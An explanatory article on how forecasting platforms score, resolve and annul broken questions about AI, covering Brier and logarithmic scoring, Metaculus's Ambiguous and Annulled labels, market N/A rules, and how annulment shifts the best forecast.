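# Annulled AI forecasting questions and their effect on track records

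## What happens to a forecast when its question's wording breaks?

A forecasting platform publishes dated questions about the future, collects probabilities from its users and scores them once the answers are known. Artificial intelligence is a regular subject, and Metaculus lists it among its main areas. The scores build up into a track record of how accurate and well calibrated a platform or forecaster has been. Sometimes a question's written conditions stop giving a usable answer, for example because a benchmark's owners withdraw it or a company reorganises its products. The platform may then annul the question, which closes it without an outcome and leaves every forecast on it unscored, so none of them count towards the track record.

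### From publication to resolution

Suppose a user proposes the question "Will an AI system score at least 90% on Benchmark B before 1 January 2027?" The resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that decide the outcome, appear under the title. Under these criteria, the question resolves Yes if the benchmark's public leaderboard shows a score of 90% or more before that date, and No otherwise.

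Moderators review proposed questions before forecasters see them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, think through edge cases and name a fallback if the data source disappears. They also recommend political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which is whether someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the criteria had been met. One of the questions that have trouble passing this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, because nobody has settled how to tell one type of AI goal from another.

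Once the question opens, forecasters enter probabilities and revise them as news arrives, until the close date. Metaculus combines the entries into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Only Metaculus administrators can then resolve the question, which means officially deciding how it came out. The score covers the whole life of the question, so an annulment can erase many months of forecasting. Within that score, a forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour.

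### How platforms score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average it over questions, and lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reported a score of 0.217 on its staff's own predictions, which it called somewhat better than chance. That score covered the 743 of 2,850 predictions that had come due and that the organisation could score as true or false.

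Scoring scales differ between platforms. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of GJ Open, a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment, describes a score that adds the squared errors for Yes and No. A 70% forecast for the correct answer then scores 0.18 instead of the 0.09 given by the simpler formula, and the worst possible score is 2.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should occur. Calibration is only part of accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be rainy. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe the standard ways of splitting a Brier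 score into components such as calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not.

A scoring rule should also reward honesty. It is a proper scoring rule if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true belief. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a die how a natural-looking rule fails. Let the score equal the probability given to whatever happened, and ask whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a false answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. The Brier score does not have this fault. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

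*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and only the first term depends on the forecaster. It is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Metaculus builds its own scores on another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which punishes confident errors much more heavily.

The effect of an annulment on a record also depends on whether the score is absolute or relative. An absolute score compares a forecast with the outcome alone. Under Metaculus's Baseline score, which is absolute, a constant 50% earns 0, and a constant 80% earns +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. A relative score compares a forecaster with other people on the same question. Metaculus's relative score is the Peer score, and participants' Peer scores on any question sum to zero. GJ Open subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's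 own and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that GJ Open's method is not a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the whole crowd forecast 80% and the answer was No. Everyone's Baseline score falls, but the Peer scores still sum to zero. If the platform removes that question, the crowd's absolute record improves and its average Peer score stays at zero, though individual forecasters' rankings may change.

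### Six fates for one broken question

In the Benchmark B example, the owners shut down the leaderboard in November 2026, when the best entry is at 88%. In December an AI company publishes a score of 93%, and an independent laboratory reproduces it. The question's criteria don't cover a closed leaderboard. The table covers a forecaster who has kept their forecast at 80% throughout.

| Fate | Decision in the example | Brier score at 80% |
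|---|---|---|
| Strict resolution: the platform follows the literal text, whatever the author meant | No, because the leaderboard never showed 90% | 0.64 |
| Resolution by intent: the platform answers what the author evidently wanted to know | Yes, because an AI system did reach 90% | 0.04 |
| Fractional resolution: the platform declares an outcome between Yes and No | 75% Yes, for instance | 0.0025 or 0.19 |
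| Clarification: the platform changes or adds to the criteria while the question is open | In November it adds that an independently reproduced score counts, and later resolves Yes | 0.04 |
| Annulment: the platform closes the question without an outcome | None | No entry |
| Reversal: the platform replaces a published resolution with a different one | No in January; Yes in March, after an archived copy of the leaderboard turns up with an entry of 91% | 0.64, then 0.04 |

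The forecast is the same in every row, but its score ranges from nearly perfect to worse than a coin toss, mostly because of a decision somebody made about the question's wording. "No entry" means the question is left out of both the total score and the question count used to average it. A score of zero, by contrast, would count as a perfect forecast on the Brier scale.

The fractional row has two figures because the ordinary definition of the Brier score doesn't cover an outcome of 0.75. An analyst can square the difference between the forecast of 0.80 and the outcome of 0.75, which gives 0.0025, or add three quarters of the score for Yes to one quarter of the score for No, which gives 0.19. Because these results differ so much, anyone publishing a track record with fractional outcomes ought to state which method they used.

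Disputes often depend on the meaning of a single word. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial archive of rulings on the betting site Polymarket, includes some rulings that followed a question's strict wording and others that followed its intent. When the company MicroStrategy renamed itself Strategy, the voters who settle disputed markets treated the two names as one firm because everybody understood what the market was about. But in a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, voters applied a technical definition of "suit" in an early dispute and again in later versions of the market. Similar disputes arise over AI products. In a market on the release of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, the dispute was over the word "released", because paying subscribers in Japan had access before the official announcement. According to the archive, this counted as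 a public launch, since anyone willing to subscribe could get in.

Metaculus resolves questions by a reasonable reading of their written words whenever it can, and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that sets out in advance how forecasters agree to be scored. It is less literal than the first row of the table, because if a named source is defunct or inadequate, the administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question rules that out. Before annulling the Benchmark B question because its leaderboard had ended, they would therefore have to decide whether the independent laboratory's result could replace it. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council, one or more named people with authority to decide the outcome, to reduce the chance that the question goes unscored. People disagree about whether annulling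 is fairer than resolving as written, and clarifications and reversals have their own rules.

### Ambiguous and Annulled on Metaculus

Metaculus has two labels for questions that end without a score for forecasters. It uses Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because news reports conflict or the expected data never appeared. This label would apply if nobody could establish what the AI system scored on Benchmark B. Metaculus uses Annulled when the facts are clear but the question is unclear, as when everyone accepts the 93% score and the only doubt is whether the criteria cover it. Metaculus also leaves Ambiguous and Annulled questions unscored in its prize competitions.

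Metaculus describes three common reasons for annulling a question. The question may be underspecified, so that its criteria don't cover what happened. It may rest on an assumption, often unstated, that turns out to be false, such as that a data source would keep using the same method. Or it may have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No, which leaves Yes and annulment as the only realistic outcomes. An example would be "Has any company secretly trained a model above a certain size?", because a leak could reveal such a model, but the absence of a leak wouldn't rule one out.

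Before April 2023, Metaculus had no "Annulled" label and used "Ambiguous" for broken wording as well. For example, one question asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added such a feature before the question opened, but the author did not know. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, although the facts were not unclear, as the present definition of that label requires. Searching only for "Annulled" will therefore miss all the earlier broken questions, but adding every Ambiguous resolution will also count questions whose wording was fine.

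### What other platforms do

GJ Open is the most similar to Metaculus, since its users forecast for a score rather than for money. When an outcome is in substantial doubt, GJ Open may refer the question to outside experts or void it, but it makes the final decision itself.

On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, so when a question can't be decided, someone has to settle who gets paid. Manifold, where users trade in a play currency and usually run their own markets, lets the creator resolve a market N/A. Manifold's *Market details* explain that this reverses every transaction, including profits a trader had already taken by selling shares. The creator can instead choose a fractional resolution. Manifold notes that if a market resolves at 75%, people who bought Yes for less than that usually gain and people who paid more usually lose. Manifold's *How bad is it to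 resolve a market as N/A?*, a page by one of the site's users, recommends a fractional resolution when the event partly happened. In 2022 the site did not enforce resolutions. A later version of Manifold's FAQ warns that a market that breaks the community guidelines may have its resolution undone or be cancelled.

Polymarket assumes by default that a market has a winner. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it. After two challenges, the outcome is decided by a vote of people who hold the token of UMA, the outside system Polymarket uses to settle such markets. A winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. *Market Resolution*, by 0xkowloon, lists "Unknown" as one of four answers the system can return, but Polymarket's resolution page sets no separate payout for it. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket did refund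 some losses in a market on a Supreme Court ruling, after the market opened later than planned and could no longer resolve Yes. The refunds covered losses on trades made before Polymarket clarified the situation.

Under a rule change that the American exchange Kalshi filed with the federal regulator of futures markets in November 2024, Kalshi sets a fair division of the payout between the two sides if missing data or another contingency makes the outcome impossible to determine. It may also postpone the contract's expiration until the data exist. The best-known use of its discretion concerned whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared briefly, dancing and mouthing lyrics, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, reports that the wider market on who would perform had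 drawn more than $47.3 million in trades. Kalshi settled the Cardi B contract at its last traded price, which Steptoe gives as 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share. A trader who had bought a Yes share at 60 cents would have lost 34 cents, whereas Manifold's N/A rule would have returned the full 60 cents.

Settling a contract at its last price can distort a track record. If an analyst entered 0.26 as the outcome of the Cardi B contract, the market's final forecast would appear exactly right, because the last price would be both the forecast and the outcome. Such contracts belong with the annulled questions, even though they paid out.

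### Annulments that nobody needs to regret

Some annulments are by design. A conditional pair on Metaculus joins two existing questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters give the probability of the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. Suppose the parent is whether it rains today and the child is whether it rains tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "if No" branch at once because its condition wasn't met, and scores the "if Yes" branch tomorrow like any other question. GJ Open also voids a conditional question when its condition fails.

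Every pair whose parent resolves Yes or No therefore produces at least one annulment, however well the questions are worded. A hundred such pairs contain two hundred conditional questions, at least a hundred of which are annulled. If a count of broken questions included these annulments, they could easily outnumber the questions that were actually broken.

Exit clauses are harder to classify. Metaculus encourages authors to state what will happen if an assumption fails, and the stated consequence may be annulment. If the author of the Benchmark B question had written that it would be annulled if the leaderboard closed, the wording would have worked as intended, but forecasters would still have lost their scores when it closed. A count of annulled AI questions needs to record annulments under exit clauses separately from untriggered conditional branches and from questions whose wording failed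 unexpectedly.

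## Is it better to annul a broken question or to resolve it as written?

In an invented example, a platform asks in January, "Will a chatbot book flights through an airline's official plug-in by 31 December?" The plug-in would let the chatbot send requests straight to the airline's booking system. The question resolves Yes if a member of the public completes a booking this way before the deadline, and No otherwise. In September an AI company gives its chatbot a general browsing agent, which operates a web browser much as a person would. The agent opens the airline's public website, chooses a seat and pays. By December thousands of travellers have used it, but no airline has released a plug-in.

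In January, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, rightly thought that browsing agents would probably learn to book flights and that airlines probably wouldn't bother with plug-ins. Anna took the question to be about plug-ins and forecast 10%. Ben thought it was about whether chatbots would book flights, treated the plug-in as an incidental detail, and forecast 80%. The table gives their Brier scores. The fractional row weights the scores for Yes and No equally.

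| Rule | Decision | Anna (10%) | Ben (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict resolution | No, because no booking went through a plug-in | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Resolution by intent | Yes, because a chatbot did book flights | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Fractional resolution | 50% Yes, for instance | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Annulment | None, because the question wrongly assumed that a chatbot would need a plug-in | No entry | No entry |

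Anna and Ben expected the same events but interpreted the question's wording differently. Resolving the question as Yes or No makes one of them look like an excellent forecaster and the other like a bad one.

### The contract argument for annulment

Metaculus bases its case for annulment on situations like this one. Its comparison of resolution criteria to a contract only holds if everyone understood the same terms. When two people read the criteria diligently and reach different but reasonable interpretations, any outcome will give one of them a poor score for reasons other than poor forecasting. The forecasts are also less informative, since the median of Anna's 10% and Ben's 80% isn't a forecast for either of the questions they had in mind. Annulment keeps both records free of scores that would have measured how Anna and Ben read the criteria.

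The contract argument depends on both interpretations being reasonable readings of the text. Ben's isn't reasonable under the wording above. He may have guessed correctly what the author cared about, but "through an airline's official plug-in" does not describe a booking made without one, so Metaculus would probably resolve the question No. If the criteria had instead said "through an official booking service provided by the airline", Anna and Ben would both have a fair claim, because the agent used the airline's public website, which is arguably such a service, but the title would still mention a plug-in. The contract argument would then apply in full. Metaculus tells authors to keep a question's title consistent with its resolution conditions, which would have prevented this dispute.

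A question can also be annulled when one of its assumptions is overturned. Suppose the AI company had abolished plug-ins in June. A forecaster who had correctly learned that an airline was building one would then lose because of another company's product decision. The literal answer would still be No, though, and Metaculus generally tries to repair a question before annulling it. If a data source makes a minor change to its method, the administrators use the new figures. If the change is substantial, they look for figures produced by the old method or for a similar source, and they annul only if they can find neither. They also use common sense when a question's wording leaves gaps. For example, the bombings of 1945 don't count for a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030.

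### Following the text

Under strict resolution, people can work out the result for themselves. Anyone who reads the flight question and checks the news in December can see that the answer is No, without knowing who will resolve it or what that person thinks of chatbots. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when people can't work out the result this way, a market stops being about its stated subject. One of its examples is a Manifold market on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. Someone investing serious money in it would have had good reason to study the market's creator as well as the war, because the creator's sympathies might affect whose account of an attack he or she believed.

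A smaller dispute prompted the essay. LessWrong's Petrov Day celebration in 2022 included a red button that took down the site's home page, and a Manifold market asked how much of the day would pass before someone pressed it. A bug let an unauthorised user press it within a couple of hours. A newcomer who saw that the page was down and bet on an answer of 10% or less would have had the facts right. The organiser then ruled that this press didn't count, and the market's estimate climbed back to about 30%. The creator eventually resolved the market N/A, which returned everyone's play money, so the newcomer would have earned nothing.

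Strict resolution also rewards people for reading the rules. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) recounts a dispute at Tradesports, a betting exchange, over whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea did launch a missile, but the department would not confirm the details, which it treated as a matter of national security, so the exchange resolved the contract No. Its spokesman said that traders had a duty to know the rules before placing an order. A trader who bet on No after noticing the clause and doubting that the department would ever comment would have profited from understanding the contract correctly.

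Even carefully written rules can resolve a question differently from what its title suggests. A reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* gives the example of a Kalshi market titled "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" Its rules defined broad-based relief and required that it come through a law or executive order. According to the commenter, the relief clearly came, but through neither route, and many traders lost money. The commenter thinks the underlying problem is complexity, because each extra condition is another way for the rules to differ from the question people thought they were answering. The flight question has the same weakness, since its author specified one mechanism and the outcome people cared about happened through another.

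Tighter wording wouldn't have saved the Petrov Day newcomer's bet either. The same commenter points out that the market could have asked when someone would take the page down "for the rest of the day". That would have prevented the dispute, but people would probably have traded at much the same prices, and the newcomer would have lost fairly.

### Following the intent

*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, another LessWrong essay, says that forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers, including whoever wrote or sponsored the question, want an answer that is faithful to the question's purpose. Suppose a travel company had commissioned the flight question to learn whether chatbots would start selling tickets. An official No would be correct about plug-ins but useless to the company. It could also mislead anyone who later searched the platform's archive for signs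 of how fast AI had progressed. The essay gives the example of a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in the first half of 2020, which could end up forecasting how quickly a country rolled out tests.

The essay compares this choice to the one between rule-based and principle-based accounting. Rule-based accounting tries to cover every eventuality, so each new loophole calls for another rule. Principle-based accounting sets general aims, such as consistency and honesty, and needs fewer rules but more trust in the accountants who apply them. Forecasting questions written entirely as rules go out of date in a similar way. In January, the flight question's writer could have added a line about browsing agents only by foreseeing them.

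In the discussion under the essay, its author argued that intent should decide between interpretations when the wording is ambiguous, but shouldn't change the result when the wording is clear. Under this rule, the flight question resolves No on its original wording, as it does under strict resolution, and could resolve Yes only if the criteria said "official booking service". A commenter replied that people disagree about what is clear, and cited a question that had confused another forecaster even though the commenter and the question's author had found it completely unambiguous. The commenter also thought the harm from uncertainty about resolutions would outweigh the benefit of an occasional better answer.

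Resolving a question by its intent also requires deciding whose intent counts. An airline executive might have asked the flight question to learn whether airlines would open their booking systems to AI companies. For that reader the plug-in was essential to the question, and No is the informative answer. Metaculus has the same difficulty with data sources. Some questions are about what a particular organisation will report, while others use its report only as an approximation to the truth, and Metaculus concedes that it is often unclear which kind a question is. On Polymarket, according to Polymarket Guide, people often take the intended meaning for granted until a dispute starts, and a clarification then defines it. By that time every trader knows which definition would pay. A platform that resolves by intent should therefore state the intent before anyone forecasts.

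Question writers can do some of this work by asking about an outcome without specifying how it must come about. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts a question on whether Democrats would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with one on whether Congress would enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280". The narrow version gives the wrong impression if Congress passes the same measure as part of another bill. The broad version is closer to what people care about but, according to the paper, harder to resolve. A broader flight question would ask whether a chatbot will complete a booking for a member of the public by any technical means.

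### Partial credit

Some events happen only in part. Suppose an airline had released a plug-in in November that found and held a seat but sent the traveller to the website to pay. Yes and No would both misdescribe this, and the platform's choice between them would greatly affect Anna's and Ben's scores. Daniel Reeves's essay on Manifold recommends resolving such questions to a fraction, which he considers very fair if that fraction best reflects what happened.

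The browsing agent is a less suitable case, because nothing about it was partial. A chatbot completed flight bookings, and no plug-in booking took place. Resolving at 50% would express doubt about what the question meant. Resolvers sometimes also use fractions to express doubt about the facts. The creator of the market on Russian weapons said that an ambiguous attack might resolve at 33% if there seemed to be a two-thirds chance that someone had staged it to blame Russia. A published resolution of 50% could therefore mean that half the event happened, that the resolver was unsure what happened, or that the resolver was unsure what the question meant. Someone using the record later would need to know which of these applied.

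If the platform sets the outcome at *f*, the method used in the table gives a forecast of *p* a score of (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), by the same algebra as for an expected Brier score. At *f* = 0.5 the second term is 0.25, so even a forecast of exactly 50% scores no better than a 50% guess on an ordinary question. Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome leaves this term out, and gives Anna 0.16 and Ben 0.09 instead of 0.41 and 0.34. Both methods put Ben ahead by 0.07.

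A creator who has no basis for choosing a fraction can resolve the market at its own price. Reeves suggests this for markets whose question is never tested, but notes that a trader with enough money could push the price to 1%, hold it there and profit when the market resolves. He thinks this would usually be too risky to try.

### Reeves's case against N/A

Reeves spends most of his essay arguing against N/A. He accepts that it is sometimes the least unfair choice but wants creators to treat it as a last resort, after seriously trying to clear up the ambiguity. One reason is that N/A throws away people's work, including that of traders who had already sold at a profit. A commenter adds that N/A makes it harder to write programs that trade on price differences between related markets.

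Defenders of N/A can answer that a market's value lies in the probabilities it showed while it was open, and readers have already seen those. Reeves agrees that annulment doesn't undo this value, but argues that in future markets, traders who think N/A is at all likely will put less work into getting the probability right.

His most serious objection is that people can use N/A to cheat. He imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. The creator wins if aliens land. If they don't, the creator points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens, lets an argument develop and proposes N/A as a fair compromise. Since N/A gives everyone their money back, the creator had a chance to win without any risk of losing.

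Reeves concludes from this that N/A may be the least unfair option if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one answer to the underlying question than under another. In the comments he says more generally that the probability of N/A should be the same in every possible world the market is meant to distinguish, though he adds that this is easier said than done.

The flight question fails the test. If a traveller had booked through a plug-in, the question would have resolved Yes without argument, so the dispute over browsing agents could only arise in a year when the literal answer was No. Suppose that in January there was a 30% chance of a plug-in booking, a 40% chance that only browsing agents would book flights and a 30% chance of neither. A No share costs 70 cents, which is a fair price under strict resolution. If the platform annuls in the browsing-agent case, the buyer:

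- loses 70 cents with probability 30%;
- gains 30 cents with probability 30%;
- gets a refund with probability 40%.

No buyers lose an average of 12 cents a share, and anyone who bought Yes at 30 cents gains the same amount. The refund favors Yes buyers, even though it looks neutral, because it is made only when No would have won.

Ben's view of the question doesn't help. If the underlying question was whether a chatbot would book flights at all, annulment could happen only in a year when the right answer was Yes, and the refund would take money from people who bought Yes. Annulment would do better on the test if the question had named one airline and that airline had disappeared in a merger, provided the merger was about as likely with or without a plug-in on its way.

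The same principle applies to one-sided questions, such as the one about a secretly trained model. Metaculus thinks such questions create bad incentives unless the platform annuls them. Annulment removes those incentives only if it also applies when a leak shows that the answer is Yes. If the platform scored only the Yes outcomes, forecasting 99% would carry almost no risk.

Reeves allows three exceptions. N/A is fine for questions that aren't really predictions, such as "Is Trump good?", and for questions whose criteria specify it in advance, such as a market on Biden beating Trump that becomes N/A if either dies before the election. N/A is also fine when an error in the criteria would make every possible resolution unfair to some traders, for instance because the creator changed the criteria after people had bet. This last exception is close to Metaculus's contract argument, though Reeves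 wants creators to look much harder for an alternative first.

### What the commenters replied

The best defence of N/A in the comments uses an example from horse racing. Forte dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. One commenter thought the Manifold market on whether he would win should have gone to N/A, as is common practice in horse-race betting, because most people had understood the question as "Will Forte win if he runs?" Another thought the answer was No because Forte didn't win. The first commenter then conceded that N/A is wrong if the creator opens the market long before the race, because whether the horse will start is then part of what people are forecasting.

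The flight question was open for almost a year, and when it opened nobody knew whether any airline would build a plug-in. Forecasters had to consider whether one would appear, which supports resolving the question as No. If an airline had already announced a plug-in for the following week and the question had asked only whether it would work, a cancelled launch would be much more like Forte's withdrawal.

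A market on the 2024 US presidential election shows how hard it can be to apply Reeves's test fairly. Traders had to choose from a fixed list of candidates, and the moderators couldn't add Kamala Harris after Joe Biden withdrew. They decided to resolve the market N/A only if Harris won, and changed the title to warn people. Others had proposed resolving it N/A whoever won, because it had already confused hundreds of traders. That proposal does better on Reeves's test, because under the moderators' rule a trader who had bet against Donald Trump would have lost the stake if Trump won and only got it back if Harris won.

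One commenter described a trader who notices an ambiguity, bets on the interpretation that pays better and plans to demand N/A if the creator rules the other way. Reeves replied that traders should ask before they bet, and that a trader's demand for N/A is a strong sign that the market shouldn't resolve N/A. But as the commenter had pointed out, the creator answers in public, so someone else may trade on the answer first. Another commenter suggested placing an initial bet and accepting the loss if the interpretation turned out to be wrong.

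Not everyone wanted fewer annulments. One creator announces in advance that a market will resolve N/A if an unlikely event (one with a chance below about 5%) occurs that is unrelated to the market's question. Reeves thought this was reasonable as long as the clause doesn't bias the price. The same creator suggested a flag for markets whose wording has become doubtful, to warn traders of the risk. Someone else proposed a side market on whether the original would resolve N/A, which Reeves thought might help a little.

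Several of these objections are weaker on Metaculus. Its forecasters have no trading profits to give back, and question authors can't use the aliens trick because only administrators resolve questions. Forecasters who are losing can still campaign for annulment, but Metaculus discourages this by demanding stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria that are first raised after a question closes. Ben could have asked in February whether a booking without a plug-in would count, so his complaint is less convincing in January, when he knows he has lost.

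### Handing the decision to a council

A platform can also choose in advance who will settle an unclear outcome. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be among its top 1% by impact. A council picks the outcome that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. With a council for the flight question, Anna and Ben would have known from the start that named people would rule on cases like the browsing agent. The council might well have said No. Having a council would have made annulment less likely without making the answer easier to guess.

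The main drawback of using an arbiter is that the rulings can be hard to predict. Gil explains that forecasters then have to forecast the ruling as well as the event, which puts off cautious people and those who came because the subject interested them. Some may also fear that the arbiter is corrupt, although Gil doubts that this is a big problem while platforms compete for users. If the question's purpose is plain and people trust the arbiter, forecasters can forecast what the question's author wanted to know. Gil thinks a somewhat loose question may then be better than a precise one that misses the point.

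An arbiter can rule on a question and still doubt the ruling. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as "a restaurant", "selling" or "regularly". One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave away its cultured meat. An arbiter tightened the definitions and ruled but, according to Gil, still wasn't certain that the ruling was correct.

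Councils also take a lot of people's time. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, words many of its entries so that a resolution council could settle them, but notes that this wording only helps if a council is willing to do the work.

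Manifold has a simpler procedure for unclear markets whose creators have gone inactive. Three moderators consider the market, and if all three agree that it leans far enough towards one interpretation, they resolve it that way. Otherwise they resolve it as N/A, though they may first wait a couple of months for the creator to return. This roughly puts Metaculus's contract argument into practice, because it is hard to blame traders for reading a question differently when three people who have studied the wording can't agree on what it means.

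### Where the positions part

Everyone in this debate claims to be fair to forecasters, but they judge fairness differently. Metaculus compares two people who read the same words and asks whether a score would punish one of them for a reasonable reading. Reeves compares the ways the year could have gone and asks whether annulment would rescue only one side. The two approaches conflict if the criteria say "official booking service". Both readings are then reasonable, so Metaculus has grounds to annul, but the dispute could still arise only if no plug-in had appeared, so annulment fails Reeves's test. His test should probably carry more weight when people trade for money, because a one-sided refund moves money from one group to another. If the score only measures forecasting skill, however, it is harder to justify penalising Ben for the question writer's loose wording.

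The positions also differ on what they offer readers. Gil observes that when a question's wording misses its purpose, who is harmed depends on who notices. Traders in the North Korean market seem to have behaved as though official confirmation would follow any launch, so readers got a useful probability of a launch and the traders took the loss from the flawed wording. Forecasters like Anna, who notice the gap, protect their scores and leave readers with a probability about plug-ins. Annulment protects Anna and Ben equally but gives readers no official answer, and whether it also distorts the platform's track record depends on which questions are annulled. Under any of these rules, the platform can easily solve part of the readers' problem by publishing a note with the resolution saying that chatbots now book flights without plug-ins.

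The remaining disagreement is about trust. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* argues that every system has to trust someone, either when the rules are written or when they are applied. Strict resolution relies on the question author's foresight, while resolution by intent and annulment both rely on the resolver's judgment, since somebody has to declare that a question is broken before it can be annulled. In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators not to exploit technicalities in their own markets and to clarify criteria that events have broken. But if the creator has also placed bets, traders have good reason to prefer the literal text, because they can check a ruling against it.

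## How does the chance of annulment change what forecasters predict?

Forecasters don't know in advance whether a platform will annul a question. But if the platform leaves annulled questions unscored, a forecast counts only if the question isn't annulled. The best forecast is therefore the chance of Yes given that the question isn't annulled, which can be quite different from the overall chance of Yes.

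### Deriving the best forecast

Let *y* be the chance that a question resolves Yes, *n* the chance that it resolves No and *a* the chance that the platform annuls it, so that the three add up to 1. A forecaster who states *p* can expect to add this much to their total Brier score:

*y*(1 − *p*)² + *n* *p*²

Annulment adds no term, because it produces no score. If *q* stands for *y*/(*y* + *n*), the same expression becomes

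(*y* + *n*) × [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score of an ordinary question whose chance of Yes is *q*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The factor in front is the chance that the question resolves, and it shrinks the expected penalty without changing which *p* minimizes it. The best forecast is therefore *q*, the probability of Yes given that the question resolves. The logarithmic score gives the same answer.

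The derivation assumes that the forecast does not affect whether the platform annuls the question. This is a safe assumption for one person among hundreds forecasting an ordinary question, but it fails when somebody uses the forecasts to decide whether the question will ever be tested.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give a more general result. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the rule stops being proper, and the best report becomes the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled to add up to 1. Annulment amounts to a weight of zero. For a Yes/No question, the result is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No:

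best odds = odds under strict resolution × (share of Yes cases kept ÷ share of No cases kept)

If the platform keeps the same share of questions that would have resolved yes as of questions that would have resolved no, annulment doesn't change the best forecast, however common it is. Reeves asks for nearly the same condition for reasons of fairness.

### The flight question at 40%, 50% and 60%

In another version of the flight example, there is a 40% chance in January that a chatbot will book flights through an airline's plug-in, as the question describes. There is a 20% chance that chatbots will book flights only through a browsing agent, and a 40% chance that they won't book flights at all. The best forecast depends on what the platform would do in the browsing-agent case.

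| Rule for the browsing-agent case | Yes | No | Annulled | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict resolution | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Annulment | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Resolution by intent | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The odds formula gives the same answer for annulment. The strict odds are 40 to 60, and the platform annuls a third of the Nos but none of the Yeses, so the best forecast is even odds, or 50%. Traders would also arrive at 50%, without any scoring rule, if N/A refunds the stake. Someone who buys a Yes share at 50 cents then has a 40% chance of gaining 50 cents, a 40% chance of losing 50 cents and a 20% chance of a refund, so the price is fair.

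Forecasters usually have to guess the ruling as well. Someone who thinks annulment and a strict No are equally likely in the browsing-agent case should enter 44% (40 divided by 90). Someone who thinks all three rulings are equally likely should enter 50%, as should someone who is certain of annulment.

The incentive to make this adjustment is weak. A forecaster who enters 40% when 50% would be best worsens their Brier score by an average of 0.01 per resolved question. On Metaculus's Baseline scale the loss is about 3 points, compared with an average score of +13 on resolved questions in Metaculus's November 2023 figures. Forecasters lose very little if they have never thought about annulment, or if they deliberately enter 40% because readers will take it as the chance of a plug-in. The crowd's median may therefore combine the answers of people who disagree only about how to treat annulment.

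### Misreading the 50%

Suppose a travel company takes the 50% as the chance that chatbots will be booking flights by December. That figure is too low, because the forecasters put that chance at 60%. If the company takes it as the chance of an airline plug-in, it is too high, because the forecasters put that chance at 40%. The 50% is correct only as the chance of a plug-in once the company excludes every future in which browsing agents alone book flights.

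The error grows when the question describes an unlikely version of a likely development. Imagine a 5% chance that a capability arrives as described, an 85% chance that it arrives in another form and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive. If the platform annuls the question in the second case, the best forecast is 5 divided by 15, or 33%. A reader could easily conclude that forecasters doubted the capability would arrive, when they thought it 90% likely. AI questions are prone to this problem because question writers often have to describe products that nobody has built yet.

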